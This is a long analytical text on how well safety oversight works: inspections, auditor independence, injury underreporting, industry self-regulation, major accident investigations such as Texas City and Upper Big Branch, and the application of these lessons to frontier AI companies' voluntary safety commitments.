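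Injury claims are an imperfect measure, because managers who have just had an inspection might discourage workers from claiming. Claims for serious injuries are harder to discourage, and the large fall in costs suggests that serious injuries fell too. Managers might also have become more careful about recording injuries, in which case the real fall was larger than 9.4%.

Lasting effects are much harder to establish without random selection. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, covers 24 studies of patients' outcomes, of which 15 found a benefit from accreditation and five found none, but better hospitals may find it easier to get accredited. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* reports no significant gains after accreditation, and possibly more deaths. One explanation it considers is that accredited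 hospitals received sicker patients, although deaths from heart attacks rose as well.

The California result depends on inspectors who report what they see. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting plants have to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client.

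Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested a different way of assigning and paying auditors in a two-year trial with 473 plants. About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. Independent engineers checked auditors' readings by measuring some of the same chimneys again.

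Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, while the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it was not. The plants they audited also cut pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

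This is strong experimental evidence that an auditor's independence affects both what the auditor reports and what the audited organisation does. But the trial tested random assignment, central payment, re-checks and accuracy bonuses together, so it can't show how much each contributed. A regulator that adopted only central payment, for example, might not get the same result.

More frequent checks are not enough by themselves. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a second Gujarat trial, in which the same researchers doubled the rate of inspection at randomly chosen plants and compliance rose only slightly. They attribute this to poor targeting, because the extra inspections found fewer extreme polluters than inspections of plants the regulator chose itself.

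The effects in California and the first Gujarat trial may outlast those of an auditor on a ward because safety inspectors can require changes that remain after they leave. The auditor raises the chance of detection for an hour or so and changes nothing else. An inspector can order a firm to put a guard on a machine, and the guard is still there the next year. In the compliance model, this makes safe conduct easier. Managers who have paid a fine may also expect to be caught next time. Neither study tested these explanations directly, but they fit what safety inspectors normally do.

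Audits in Gujarat continued, and plants could expect the next auditor to report honestly too, so the chance of detection stayed high. Emissions might well rise again if plants went back to choosing and paying their own auditors. A machine guard in California, by contrast, protects the operator's hand even if the inspector never returns.

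## Injury records, certificates and industry self-regulation

Inspectors visit only occasionally. Between visits, customers and regulators judge an organisation mostly by its own injury log, or by a certificate or membership meant to show that it takes safety seriously. A log may list few injuries because few people get hurt or because injuries go unreported. A certificate can make firms safer, but it can also attract firms that were already safe.

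### What reaches the log

US employers must log work injuries that need more than first aid. Suppose an operator at the packaging plant cuts her hand while clearing a jam. She has to tell her supervisor, the supervisor has to pass it on, and whoever keeps the log has to agree that the cut needed more than first aid. If each step happens 80% of the time, only about half of the injuries that belong in the log get there (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Each person may also have a reason to stop the report. The operator might expect to be blamed for skipping the lock, and the supervisor might be a week from a bonus for an injury-free quarter.

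To find out how many injuries are missing from an employer's log, researchers need a second record that the employer doesn't control. Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008) compared the injury logs of 38 construction contractors with medical insurance claims. The logs left out 47% of the injuries they should have included at firms with a good safety climate, and 81% at firms with a poor one.

So out of every 100 such injuries, a firm with a good climate logged 53 and a firm with a poor climate logged 19. The second firm could injure almost three times as many people as the first and still log the same number. A client who chose contractors by their injury rates might well hire the more dangerous one. The missing injuries also make firms with a poor climate look safer than they are in survey research, so the true link between climate and injuries may be stronger than studies based on company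 logs suggest.

Construction is only one industry, and claims are an imperfect check because some injured workers never make one. A later survey, *Organizational Safety Climate and Supervisor Safety Enforcement* (Probst, 2015), had similar results. It asked 1,238 employees of 33 organisations about accidents they had not reported. Employees whose supervisors enforced the safety rules left fewer accidents unreported, while the link with the organisation's overall climate was less consistent. But the same employees described both their supervisors and their own unreported accidents, so someone with a grudge could have exaggerated both the supervisor's failings and the number of accidents.

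Deaths are harder to hide than cut hands, but much rarer. Even a complete injury log is a poor measure of process safety. BP's Texas City refinery, for example, had a low injury rate before the 2005 explosion.

### Better-led teams that recorded more errors

Amy Edmondson, who studies organisational behaviour at Harvard, came across the reporting problem while studying drug errors in hospitals. Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, found that detected error rates across eight hospital units were higher where staff gave their nurse manager and their unit better ratings. She had expected units with better leadership and working relationships to make fewer errors.

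Her explanation is that the rate depends on staff's willingness to report errors as well as on how many they make, and that willingness may matter more when an error could have serious consequences for whoever admits it. As a formula:

recorded errors = actual errors × share reported

Suppose unit A makes 20 errors and reports 80% of them, while unit B makes 30 and reports 30%. The record shows 16 errors for A and 9 for B, although A is safer. If the hospital praises B and demands an explanation from A, A's staff can lower their figure to 9 without preventing any errors, by reporting 45% of them instead of 80%.

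Trends can mislead in the same way. If a new manager in unit B cuts errors from 30 to 25 and persuades staff to report 80% of them, the recorded number rises from 9 to 20. Anyone who saw only the record would conclude that she had made the unit much more dangerous.

Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes Edmondson on why a group may hide errors more than its members would individually. People want their colleagues to accept them and their superiors to promote them, which can make the consequences of admitting an error seem worse than they are.

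Eight units is a very small sample, and the better-led units may have made more errors for some other reason, such as having sicker patients who needed more drugs. A unit can also report 16 errors because it is candid or because it is careless, so a high count is not a good sign in itself. One way to tell the difference is to compare minor events with serious ones. If two plants each send three people to hospital in a year, but one reports 200 near misses and the other reports five, most near misses at the second plant are probably going unreported.

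### The chemical industry's pledge

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in the late 1980s with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

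Responsible Care had ten guiding principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices, but it set no targets for results. One code required the "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases". As King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a company could meet this by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress every year and sent in a report signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

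Economists would expect such a programme to fail in two ways. Companies with poor records might join to hide among better ones, and members might do only the paperwork. Other scholars thought it could work without punishment, because members would shame poor performers, absorb new values and teach one another better methods. King and Lenox tested these predictions using emissions data from 3,606 US chemical plants from 1987 to 1996.

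They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and calculated how far each plant's emissions were above or below that level. In 1990, companies that emitted more than was normal for their branch were more likely to be members. So were companies in dirtier branches, larger companies and those with better-known names.

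Membership did not seem to speed up improvement. In two of the four main analyses, members improved more slowly than non-members, even after allowing for dirty companies usually improving faster than clean ones. The other two, which compared each company or plant with itself over time, showed no significant difference, but they relied on the few companies that joined or left during the study. King and Lenox are therefore confident only that the programme did not help, and are more cautious about whether it did harm.

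The whole industry's emissions fell by nearly half over the same period, so members could truthfully advertise large reductions. Only a comparison with non-members showed that the programme probably did not cause them. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency.

The plants reported these emissions themselves, so Edmondson's problem applies here too. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have looked dirtier because they reported more carefully. That could explain the difference in 1990, but it explains less convincingly why members didn't improve faster, unless their reporting kept getting more thorough.

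Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later used different methods and reached a more negative conclusion. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, they followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase would cancel out roughly four years of progress.

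### The dispute over accidents

The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. They estimated that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 such accidents a year per 100 member plants, a reduction of 69%.

Members may have kept the promises that were in their own interest. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue in the slides for *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* that fewer accidents save a company money on liability and insurance, and that closer attention from managers can do a lot to reduce accidents at low cost. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and the law did not limit several of the pollutants, so a company gained little by emitting less of them.

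This is plausible, but the 69% estimate is fragile. Member plants had more accidents than the others, at 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12. The large benefit appears only because the model estimates that members would have had 4.31 without the programme, almost four times the rate at non-member plants. Members may well have run more hazardous plants, but that is a very large difference to infer. The estimate is also significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than usual, and a second method that matched similar plants gave a reduction of 0.66 instead of 2.99.

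Because companies chose whether to join, the researchers looked for something that influenced membership but not accidents. They used the share of a company's toxic emissions that the law already obliged it to cut. A company with a high share would have to clean up anyway, so joining would cost it little extra. The method fails if these companies also handle more dangerous materials. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, used the same measure but expected companies with a high share to be less likely to join, because their costs were already high. Li and colleagues applied a similar model to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant effect of membership on accidents. Either the benefit faded after the early years, as they suggest, or it was always small.

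The association had meanwhile recognised that the programme lacked credibility. From 2005 it required every member to have its management system certified by an outside body, as critics had asked. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) found no significant effect of certification on accidents (*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*), and Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) found none on emissions (*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*).

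The study could have missed a moderate reduction in accidents, since its 2014 version included only 150 of them. Emissions are not rare, so the emissions result is more informative. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King lists impartial checks as a feature of programmes that work, and cites a government report that credits his research with helping Responsible Care to achieve its promise. The emissions result fits poorly with both claims. Perhaps the certifiers checked whether a company had a management system, rather than how much it emitted. If companies also chose and paid their certifiers, as is usual for such certificates, the certifiers had the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors under the old system.

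Responsible Care required members to tell the public about their safety and environmental policies. In 1992 a campaigning organisation, the Public Interest Research Group, tested this by phoning 192 member plants and asking nine questions about those policies. According to Li and colleagues, 58% of the plants responded, and only 17% of those, about 19 plants, answered all nine questions. By 1998 the companies had begun to review one another's programmes, but when the group tried again, only 25% of plants were willing and able to give the information. Plants may be less open with campaigners than with neighbours, but the programme promised openness to both. The association also refused to tell Li and colleagues which companies had been members in past years, despite their repeated calls and emails.

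The programme may have protected the industry's reputation better than it reduced emissions. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry set up its self-regulatory body.

### Which firms get certified

OHSAS 18001 was for many years the main international standard for managing health and safety at work, until ISO 45001 replaced it. To be certified, a firm must set up certain processes, such as identifying hazards and investigating accidents, and an outside certifier checks that they exist. The standard does not set a maximum injury rate, so a certificate does not directly show that a firm is safe.

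*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) compared certification records from 1995 to 2016 with US government data on injuries and illnesses at individual workplaces. Workplaces that went on to get a certificate already had fewer cases than comparable ones. After certification, their number of cases fell by a further 20% relative to similar workplaces without a certificate.

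An invented example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose that firms that later get a certificate start with 40 injuries a year per 1,000 workers, and other firms start with 50. A few years later, the other firms' rate has fallen by 10%, to 45. The certified firms' rate would probably have fallen by 10% without the certificate too, to 36, but it is 29. The gap between the groups is now 16 injuries per 1,000 workers. Nine of these are explained by the lower injury rate that firms seeking a certificate already had, and seven by what changed afterwards.

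A customer choosing a supplier can use the whole gap, because it doesn't matter why certified firms are safer. A government considering compulsory certification should count only the seven, and even that may be too optimistic, because firms forced to get a certificate might put less effort into it than firms that volunteered.

Viswanathan and colleagues' method assumes that certified and uncertified workplaces would have followed the same trend without certification. But a firm that has just appointed a better manager might get certified and also have fewer injuries, without the certificate causing the drop. *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) found that 211 US-listed manufacturers did better on safety after certification, but also on sales growth, productivity and profits. Sales may have grown because customers prefer certified suppliers,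 but gains on all four measures would also be expected if the firms were improving generally.

The government's injury data come from employers' own logs, so they have the gaps that Probst and colleagues found. As with California's inspections, the true reduction could be larger or smaller than the estimate if certification changes how fully firms record injuries. The evidence for ISO 45001 is indirect. Viswanathan and colleagues expect similar results from it because it is based on the old standard.

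The OHSAS 18001 certificate attracted safer workplaces, whereas Responsible Care attracted dirtier companies. This is probably because OHSAS 18001 required an outside check from the start, which costs a badly run firm more than a well-run one. Responsible Care required only a self-assessment in its early years, and the companies with the worst reputations had the most to gain from joining.

### Regulators and rivals who can check

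Some commitments do lead to better conduct. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied US industrial plants under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Plants could commit to finding, reporting and correcting their own violations in return for lower penalties, and the study tested whether compliance improved afterwards.

Plants were more likely to follow through on their commitments if regulators closely monitored them and their competitors, and less likely if they had made the commitments under an explicit threat of punishment. Short and Toffel also found that plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through, and concluded that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

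In the compliance model, surveillance raises the chance of detection. The finding about threats suggests motives matter too. A plant that volunteers may place some value on complying, while one that signs up to escape a penalty has what it wanted as soon as it signs. However, the researchers did not assign surveillance or threats at random, and regulators may mainly threaten the plants least likely to improve.

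The usual example of self-regulation that works is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US nuclear operators founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. Joseph Rees (1994) called his book about it *Hostages of Each Other* because operators believed that another serious accident at any plant could ruin them all. INPO inspects and rates each plant, using teams that include staff from other operators. The operators' chief executives see one another's ratings at a private meeting, so a poor rating is embarrassing. It can also raise the plant's insurance premiums.

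| | Responsible Care as first designed | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The company itself | Visiting teams, including staff from other operators |
| What they check | Whether management practices are in place | How the plant actually runs |
| After a poor result | Offers of help | Embarrassment, higher premiums, possible referral to the regulator |
| Members | About 180 companies, many of them competitors | A few dozen operators with little competition |

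INPO can credibly threaten to refer a plant to the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the Commission its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the Commission ordered a shutdown. Rees called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet" and considered INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

It is hard to confirm that INPO's design made plants safer. Every US operator belonged to INPO, so researchers could not compare members with non-members, whereas they could for Responsible Care. The regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience, so plants might have become safer anyway. Serious accidents are too rare to show whether INPO made a difference, which was also a problem for the survey of nuclear plant staff. INPO keeps its ratings confidential, which probably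 makes staff more candid with the visiting teams but makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the ratings predict anything.

The two programmes in the table also differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which difference mattered. Peer review alone was probably not decisive, because the chemical companies had it from 1996 without obvious benefit, though their reviewers did not look for breaches of regulations. Outside certification did not help noticeably either. The main remaining explanations are a check on actual operations, a penalty for a bad result, and a small group of companies that would all suffer from one member's accident. King and Lenox suggest, as a hypothesis, that penalties imposed by "informed outsiders" may be necessary.

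The Gujarat trial is better evidence for the value of independent checks. But its auditors worked under a government regulator that could punish a plant, so the trial does not show that an industry could get the same result by regulating itself.

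## Accident investigations: what was written and what was done

An injury log contains what a company chose to record. After a disaster, investigators can demand emails, budgets, maintenance files and sworn testimony, so they see conduct that nobody expected an outsider to examine. In the five cases here, practice departed from policy for different reasons. Some managers hid hazards from inspectors, others gradually got used to a fault, and others apparently believed in their policy but lacked the money, training or authority to carry it out.

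### A refinery with a good injury rate

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery restarted a unit after maintenance. For over three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without letting any out. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, the liquid stood at 158 feet, but the control screen showed 7.9 feet. Liquid then shot out of a vent stack and the vapour ignited. The explosion killed 15 contractors in and around trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the release.

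The most detailed account is *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. Its investigators reviewed over 30,000 documents, held 370 interviews and tested the instruments. They also read the control computer's records of five years of earlier startups. In more than three quarters of them, the liquid had risen above the range the gauge could measure, and in nearly half it had stayed there for more than an hour. Operators had not reported this, and managers had not looked at the computer's records. In the 2005 startup that ended in the explosion, staff ticked off critical steps that they had not carried out.

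The operators' conduct fits Snook's practical drift. The written procedure was out of date and did not address recurring problems, so the operators had come to believe they could alter it. But the investigators also traced the accident to decisions made much higher in the organisation.

BP's stated goal was "no accidents, no harm to people", and its safety policy set managers 91 mandatory expectations. In practice, managers judged safety mainly by the injury rate, in which a death counted the same as any other recordable injury. In July 2004 the refinery reported to a visiting executive that its injury rate was its best ever. Yet leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. A programme in which people observed one another at work produced 48,000 safety observations in 2004 but did not usually cover process safety.

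Bonuses reflected the same priorities. Cost made up 50% of the bonus score and safety 10%, and in 2003–2004 the only safety measure was the injury rate. Until 2003 the formula had also included how many process safety tasks the site closed. The closure rate fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the process safety manager linked the fall to the change in the formula. Budgets were also tight in those years, so the change may not explain the whole fall.

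Managers had been warned repeatedly. A 2002 study counted over 80 hydrocarbon releases in two years and raised serious concerns about a major accident. A follow-up blamed the refinery's condition on a decade of maintenance cuts. In January 2005, consultants who had surveyed 1,080 employees reported an exceptional fear of catastrophe. Their questionnaire detected the danger, unlike the one used on Snorre A. On 15 March, eight days before the explosion, the site's safety plan warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

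The refinery's top manager had commissioned the survey himself and accepted its findings. When BP's refining executives ordered a 25% budget cut for 2005, he argued that it was too deep and won back less than half of it. The executives considered intervening at Texas City but decided against it because the injury rate had improved. A 2004 report to BP's chief executive described real advances in safety but left out the three deaths and three major accidents at the refinery that year. Some people at the top may therefore have believed that the policy was working, so hypocrisy is too simple an explanation for the gap between policy and practice.

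A second inquiry, by the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), examined all five of BP's US refineries. The panel, known as the Baker panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker, found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of good process safety.

The Chemical Safety Board concluded that cost-cutting had impaired process safety, while the Baker panel said it lacked the information to decide whether BP had ever intentionally withheld resources to save money. CNNMoney's *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* (2007) reported that the panel had found no evidence of intentional scrimping, which sounds closer to clearing BP than the panel's own wording does. The two inquiries' findings are compatible, because a budget cut can make a plant more dangerous whatever the intention behind it. Managers did have some room to resist cuts.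 When BP ordered an earlier 25% cut in 1999, the head of another refinery thought it unsafe and refused to carry it out in full.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration fined BP $21 million for 301 violations that it classed as wilful. In US law, a wilful violation can involve either intentional disregard of the rules or plain indifference to them, so the penalty does not establish intent.

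### A missing record at Boeing

After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Congress ordered the FAA to set up an expert panel on the company's safety culture. The panel held more than 250 interviews and read over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. In February 2024 it reported a disconnect between senior managers and the rest of the workforce over safety culture. The panel had not seen objective evidence of a commitment to safety that matched Boeing's descriptions. Boeing had reorganised the staff who approve aircraft on the FAA's behalf to protect them from pressure, but the panel thought managers could still retaliate against them.

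The panel had done most of its work by 5 January 2024, when a door plug, which covers an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, found that four bolts had been missing since the aircraft left the factory. Workers there had opened the plug so that contractors could repair rivets. Boeing's procedure required a record of the removal, which would have triggered an inspection once the plug was closed, but nobody made the record.

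Investigators worked this out from the recovered plug, interviews and a photograph of the closed plug without its bolts. They never established who had opened the plug. In its 2025 report the NTSB blamed Boeing for failing to give workers the training, guidance and oversight they needed to follow the procedure consistently. It also found that Boeing had known of problems with the procedure for about ten years and that its attempts to fix them had not worked.

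This looks more like a policy without the means to carry it out than a deception. The procedure was sensible, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that workers left the bolts out to save time. But the longer a company knows that its staff do not follow a safety rule, the harder it is to tell an ineffective fix from decoupling.

Later allegations also point to production pressure. In September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that, in one of them, a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague, who held delegated authority, to approve an aircraft the colleague considered non-compliant so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. If that is correct, the expert panel had identified a real weakness.

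### The foam that hit Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle's original specification did not allow the tank to shed debris of this kind, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights for which it had pictures. After each safe landing, managers found it easier to treat the foam as a maintenance problem, which is a clear case of the normalisation of deviance.

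While Columbia was still in orbit, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the damaged wing. Managers did not pursue these requests, partly because the engineers could not show that the pictures were necessary. The manager who led the mission team had written in an email that NASA's justification for flying after an earlier foam strike was "lousy", but she did not treat the new strike as a danger to the crew.

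The investigators also found an email that one engineer, Rodney Rocha, had written but not sent. In it, he called the refusal to seek pictures wrong and reminded his readers of the NASA posters that read "If it's not safe, say so". He told the investigators that he had not wanted to go over his superiors' heads. He had taken the posters seriously, but NASA had given him no way to get his concerns acted on.

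Some engineers and managers had doubted that light foam could seriously damage the wing. To test this, the investigators fired a block of foam at a wing panel, and it made a hole about 16 inches across. The doubters were wrong, but the test does not show that they were insincere.

### Two sets of books at Upper Big Branch

On 5 April 2010, an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia. Its owner, Massey Energy, had a slogan that put safety first and production second. Federal law requires a mine to record hazards in an examination book that miners and inspectors can read. The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) reported in 2011 that managers at Upper Big Branch had recorded some hazards only in internal production and maintenance books.

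They also illegally warned crews that inspectors were coming. Guards at the gate radioed the mine office, which telephoned the crews underground, giving them time to correct or hide problems before the inspectors reached the coal face. In the compliance model, these warnings kept the chance of detection low even on the day of an inspection. The mine's security chief denied the practice to investigators, and in 2011 a jury convicted him of lying to them and of trying to destroy documents.

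At Texas City, people wrote down the danger and sent the documents to their superiors. Managers at Upper Big Branch recorded hazards for their own use in running the mine but kept the information from people who could have stopped work. This is decoupling in bad faith, though some miners may have taken part unwillingly. Miners testified that managers had intimidated them, and MSHA had received no complaint about underground conditions for about four years.

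The concealment was only partial. MSHA had issued 515 citations and orders at the mine in 2009 alone, so its inspectors knew the mine often broke the rules. Knowing more about the remaining hazards might have persuaded them to act more forcefully, but they already had grounds to do so.

### A submersible outside the rules

OceanGate's submersible Titan imploded on a dive to the wreck of the Titanic in June 2023, killing all five people on board. The company had never had the vessel certified by an outside body. In a 2019 blog post defending this, OceanGate argued that most accidents come from operator error, and that safe operation depends on a company's culture, which certifiers do not assess. It offered its safety culture as a reason to do without an outside check.

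After the loss of the submersible Titan, the US Coast Guard (2025) found that OceanGate's practices differed widely from its written safety rules. OceanGate had dismissed its director of marine operations in 2018 after he criticised Titan in an inspection report. People on a 2022 dive heard a loud bang as Titan surfaced, and its sensors recorded a change in the hull's behaviour afterwards. The company had promoted these sensors as a warning system, but did not properly investigate the change and continued to dive. The Coast Guard established this from sensor data, wreckage, company records and former employees' testimony.

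Titan is the hardest of the five cases to classify. The Coast Guard found that OceanGate had intimidated staff and avoided regulation, which resembles concealment. But its chief executive, Stockton Rush, died piloting the Titan, so he presumably believed it was safe enough. The employees who disagreed had no authority to stop him.

### How hindsight and selection affect the evidence

Knowing that a refinery exploded changes how people read its old emails. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who know how an event turned out rate that outcome as more likely than people who do not, and are mostly unaware that the knowledge has affected their judgement. A manager's note that a gauge needs repair may have been one of hundreds that week, but after an explosion it looks like an ignored warning.

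Selection is a separate problem that would remain even if investigators had perfect judgement. Suppose 400 of 1,000 refineries have files full of neglected warnings. Each of those 400 has a 2% chance of an explosion over some period, and each of the others has a 0.5% chance. We would expect eight explosions in the first group and three in the second, so investigators would find neglected warnings after eight of the 11 explosions. But they would find the same if eight of every 11 refineries had such files and the warnings made no difference to the risk. Investigators who visit only refineries that exploded cannot tell these two situations apart.

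Documents written before an accident are a good reply to the charge that investigators read warnings into the record with hindsight. Before the explosion at Texas City, the site's safety plan included a prediction that someone would die, and the safety manager wrote in February 2005 that he believed the site was on the verge of something bigger. Such documents do not solve the selection problem, because managers at refineries that never exploded may have written similar ones, perhaps to win a larger budget.

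Comparisons from before the accident are more useful because they weren't made to explain it. In August 2004 the process safety manager calculated that Texas City accounted for over 90% of BP's refining losses from process safety incidents that year. An industry benchmark for 2004 ranked the refinery near the bottom of 82 US refineries for how much of the time its equipment was available to run. The refinery was large and unusually complex, which explains some of the losses, but these figures show that it was already in worse condition than other refineries.

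The Baker panel reduced the selection problem by examining four refineries that had not exploded as well as Texas City. It found serious weaknesses in process safety at all five, including tolerance of major departures from safe practice. This is evidence that the weaknesses reported at Texas City were not just a product of hindsight. They did not make a disaster certain, however, since the other four refineries had them too. The panel also found differences between the refineries, such as a very open and trusting atmosphere at Cherry Point and a lack of trust at Texas City, Toledo and Whiting.

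A fire killed two workers at Toledo in 2022. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) connects that fire with the Texas City accident, but one fatal fire 15 years after the panel's report is weak evidence that the panel's assessments predict accidents.

The reports also differ in how complete they are. BP voluntarily supplied documents and interviews, according to a news release from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, whereas Massey's chief executive and more than a dozen other managers declined to be interviewed about Upper Big Branch. Boeing had no record of the door plug's removal. A company that cooperates and keeps good records may therefore look worse than one that does neither, just as a candid hospital unit can look worse because it reports more errors.

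Investigators also have to decide where an explanation should stop. The Columbia investigators criticised inquiries that go no further than repairing the part that broke and retraining the person nearest to it. The criticism is fair, but Hopkins warns that an inquiry can also stop too early at "poor culture". The Texas City report is useful because it specifies what the poor culture consisted of, such as a bonus formula, overdue repairs and reports that left out deaths. A company can change these, and an outsider can check whether it has.

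Several of these inquiries blamed culture, but they influenced one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent findings would be. The Chemical Safety Board used the Columbia investigation as a model, and two members of the Baker panel had taken part in official work on Columbia or written about it.

### Lessons drawn for AI

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this literature to AI. They argue that a good score on AUC, a common measure of how well a model sorts cases into categories, describes one component, whereas safety depends on how people, incentives and machines work together.

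According to one analysis, six failings recur in disasters and are also present in AI development. Organisations underestimate risks, put growth ahead of safety, work in a constant rush and discourage bad news. They assume that safe components add up to a safe system, and they push responsibility onto operators and users. The Texas City refinery had most of these failings. An internal inquiry into a fire there in 2004 concluded that "Bad news is not encouraged".

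Kroll and colleagues take their cases from disasters, so their argument has the same selection problem as the accident reports. The six failings may also be common in firms with good records. Many of their AI examples are older or narrower systems, such as a healthcare algorithm that used a patient's past costs to estimate medical need. The parallels are reasonable hypotheses about frontier AI companies, but they do not show how common the failings are in those companies.

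They also claim that the hazards behind such disasters were well known beforehand and that people did not act on them. That is true of Texas City. But elsewhere in the paper they follow Perrow in suggesting that designers would probably have removed a failure if they had foreseen it. Both can happen. A company needs better analysis if it did not foresee a danger, and someone with the authority to act if it knew about it.

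The advice to assume that people generally act in good faith suits most of the five cases, but an investigator who assumed good faith at Upper Big Branch might not have looked for a second set of books.

Their most useful warning, borrowed from the sociologist Susan Silbey, is that engineers treat safety culture as something a company can install, like an operating system. They argue that culture affects which actions people think are possible and legitimate, but does not ensure that anyone takes them. A culture can permit a junior engineer to object to a launch, but whether the objection stops the launch depends on whether managers agreed beforehand to treat it as decisive. NASA's posters gave Rocha permission to speak, but managers had made no such agreement.

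A company can appoint an official critic, but Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which people merely assigned to disagree had little effect on their group. They doubt that a critic can change much without independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and influence over decisions. Similarly, documents help only if people use them to make decisions. At Texas City, people checked off steps that nobody had taken, which made the work appear to be under control.

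They give the "error budget" that large internet companies use as an example of a commitment that can work. Managers agree in advance how much downtime a service may have, and if downtime exceeds that amount, engineers can delay new features. Managers can still overrule them, but doing so is deliberately burdensome and requires a formal review afterwards. This puts engineers in a stronger position than if they had to argue each case under deadline pressure.

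An error budget suits downtime because failures are frequent and soon cost the company money, so managers can learn from them. Catastrophes are too rare to give managers regular feedback. Kroll and colleagues accept that a company may bind itself when safety serves its long-term interests, but they think outside forces such as regulation have to bind it when the two conflict.

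## AI companies: scoring published commitments

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, have publicly made a series of safety promises since 2023. They have mostly judged for themselves whether they kept those promises, as chemical companies did in the early years of Responsible Care. Several outside groups now score the AI companies, but they must rely largely on documents the companies chose to publish.

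### The promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House. Eight more signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to have staff and outside experts probe new models for dangerous abilities (red-teaming), to share information about risks, and to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. They also promised to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. The White House did not specify how much of this would be enough, and gave nobody the job of checking.

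In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and a few others joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangers the company tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. A company might promise, for example, not to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until it has working safeguards. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

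### Points for disclosure

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its models. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator, so news reports and leaks did not count.

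The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3% (25 of 30 points), and Apple lowest, with 13.3%. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions, and the whole team then settled the rest. Because companies earned about half of the points, two people guessing at that rate would have agreed about half the time. The scores therefore depended considerably on how a scorer interpreted vague promises.

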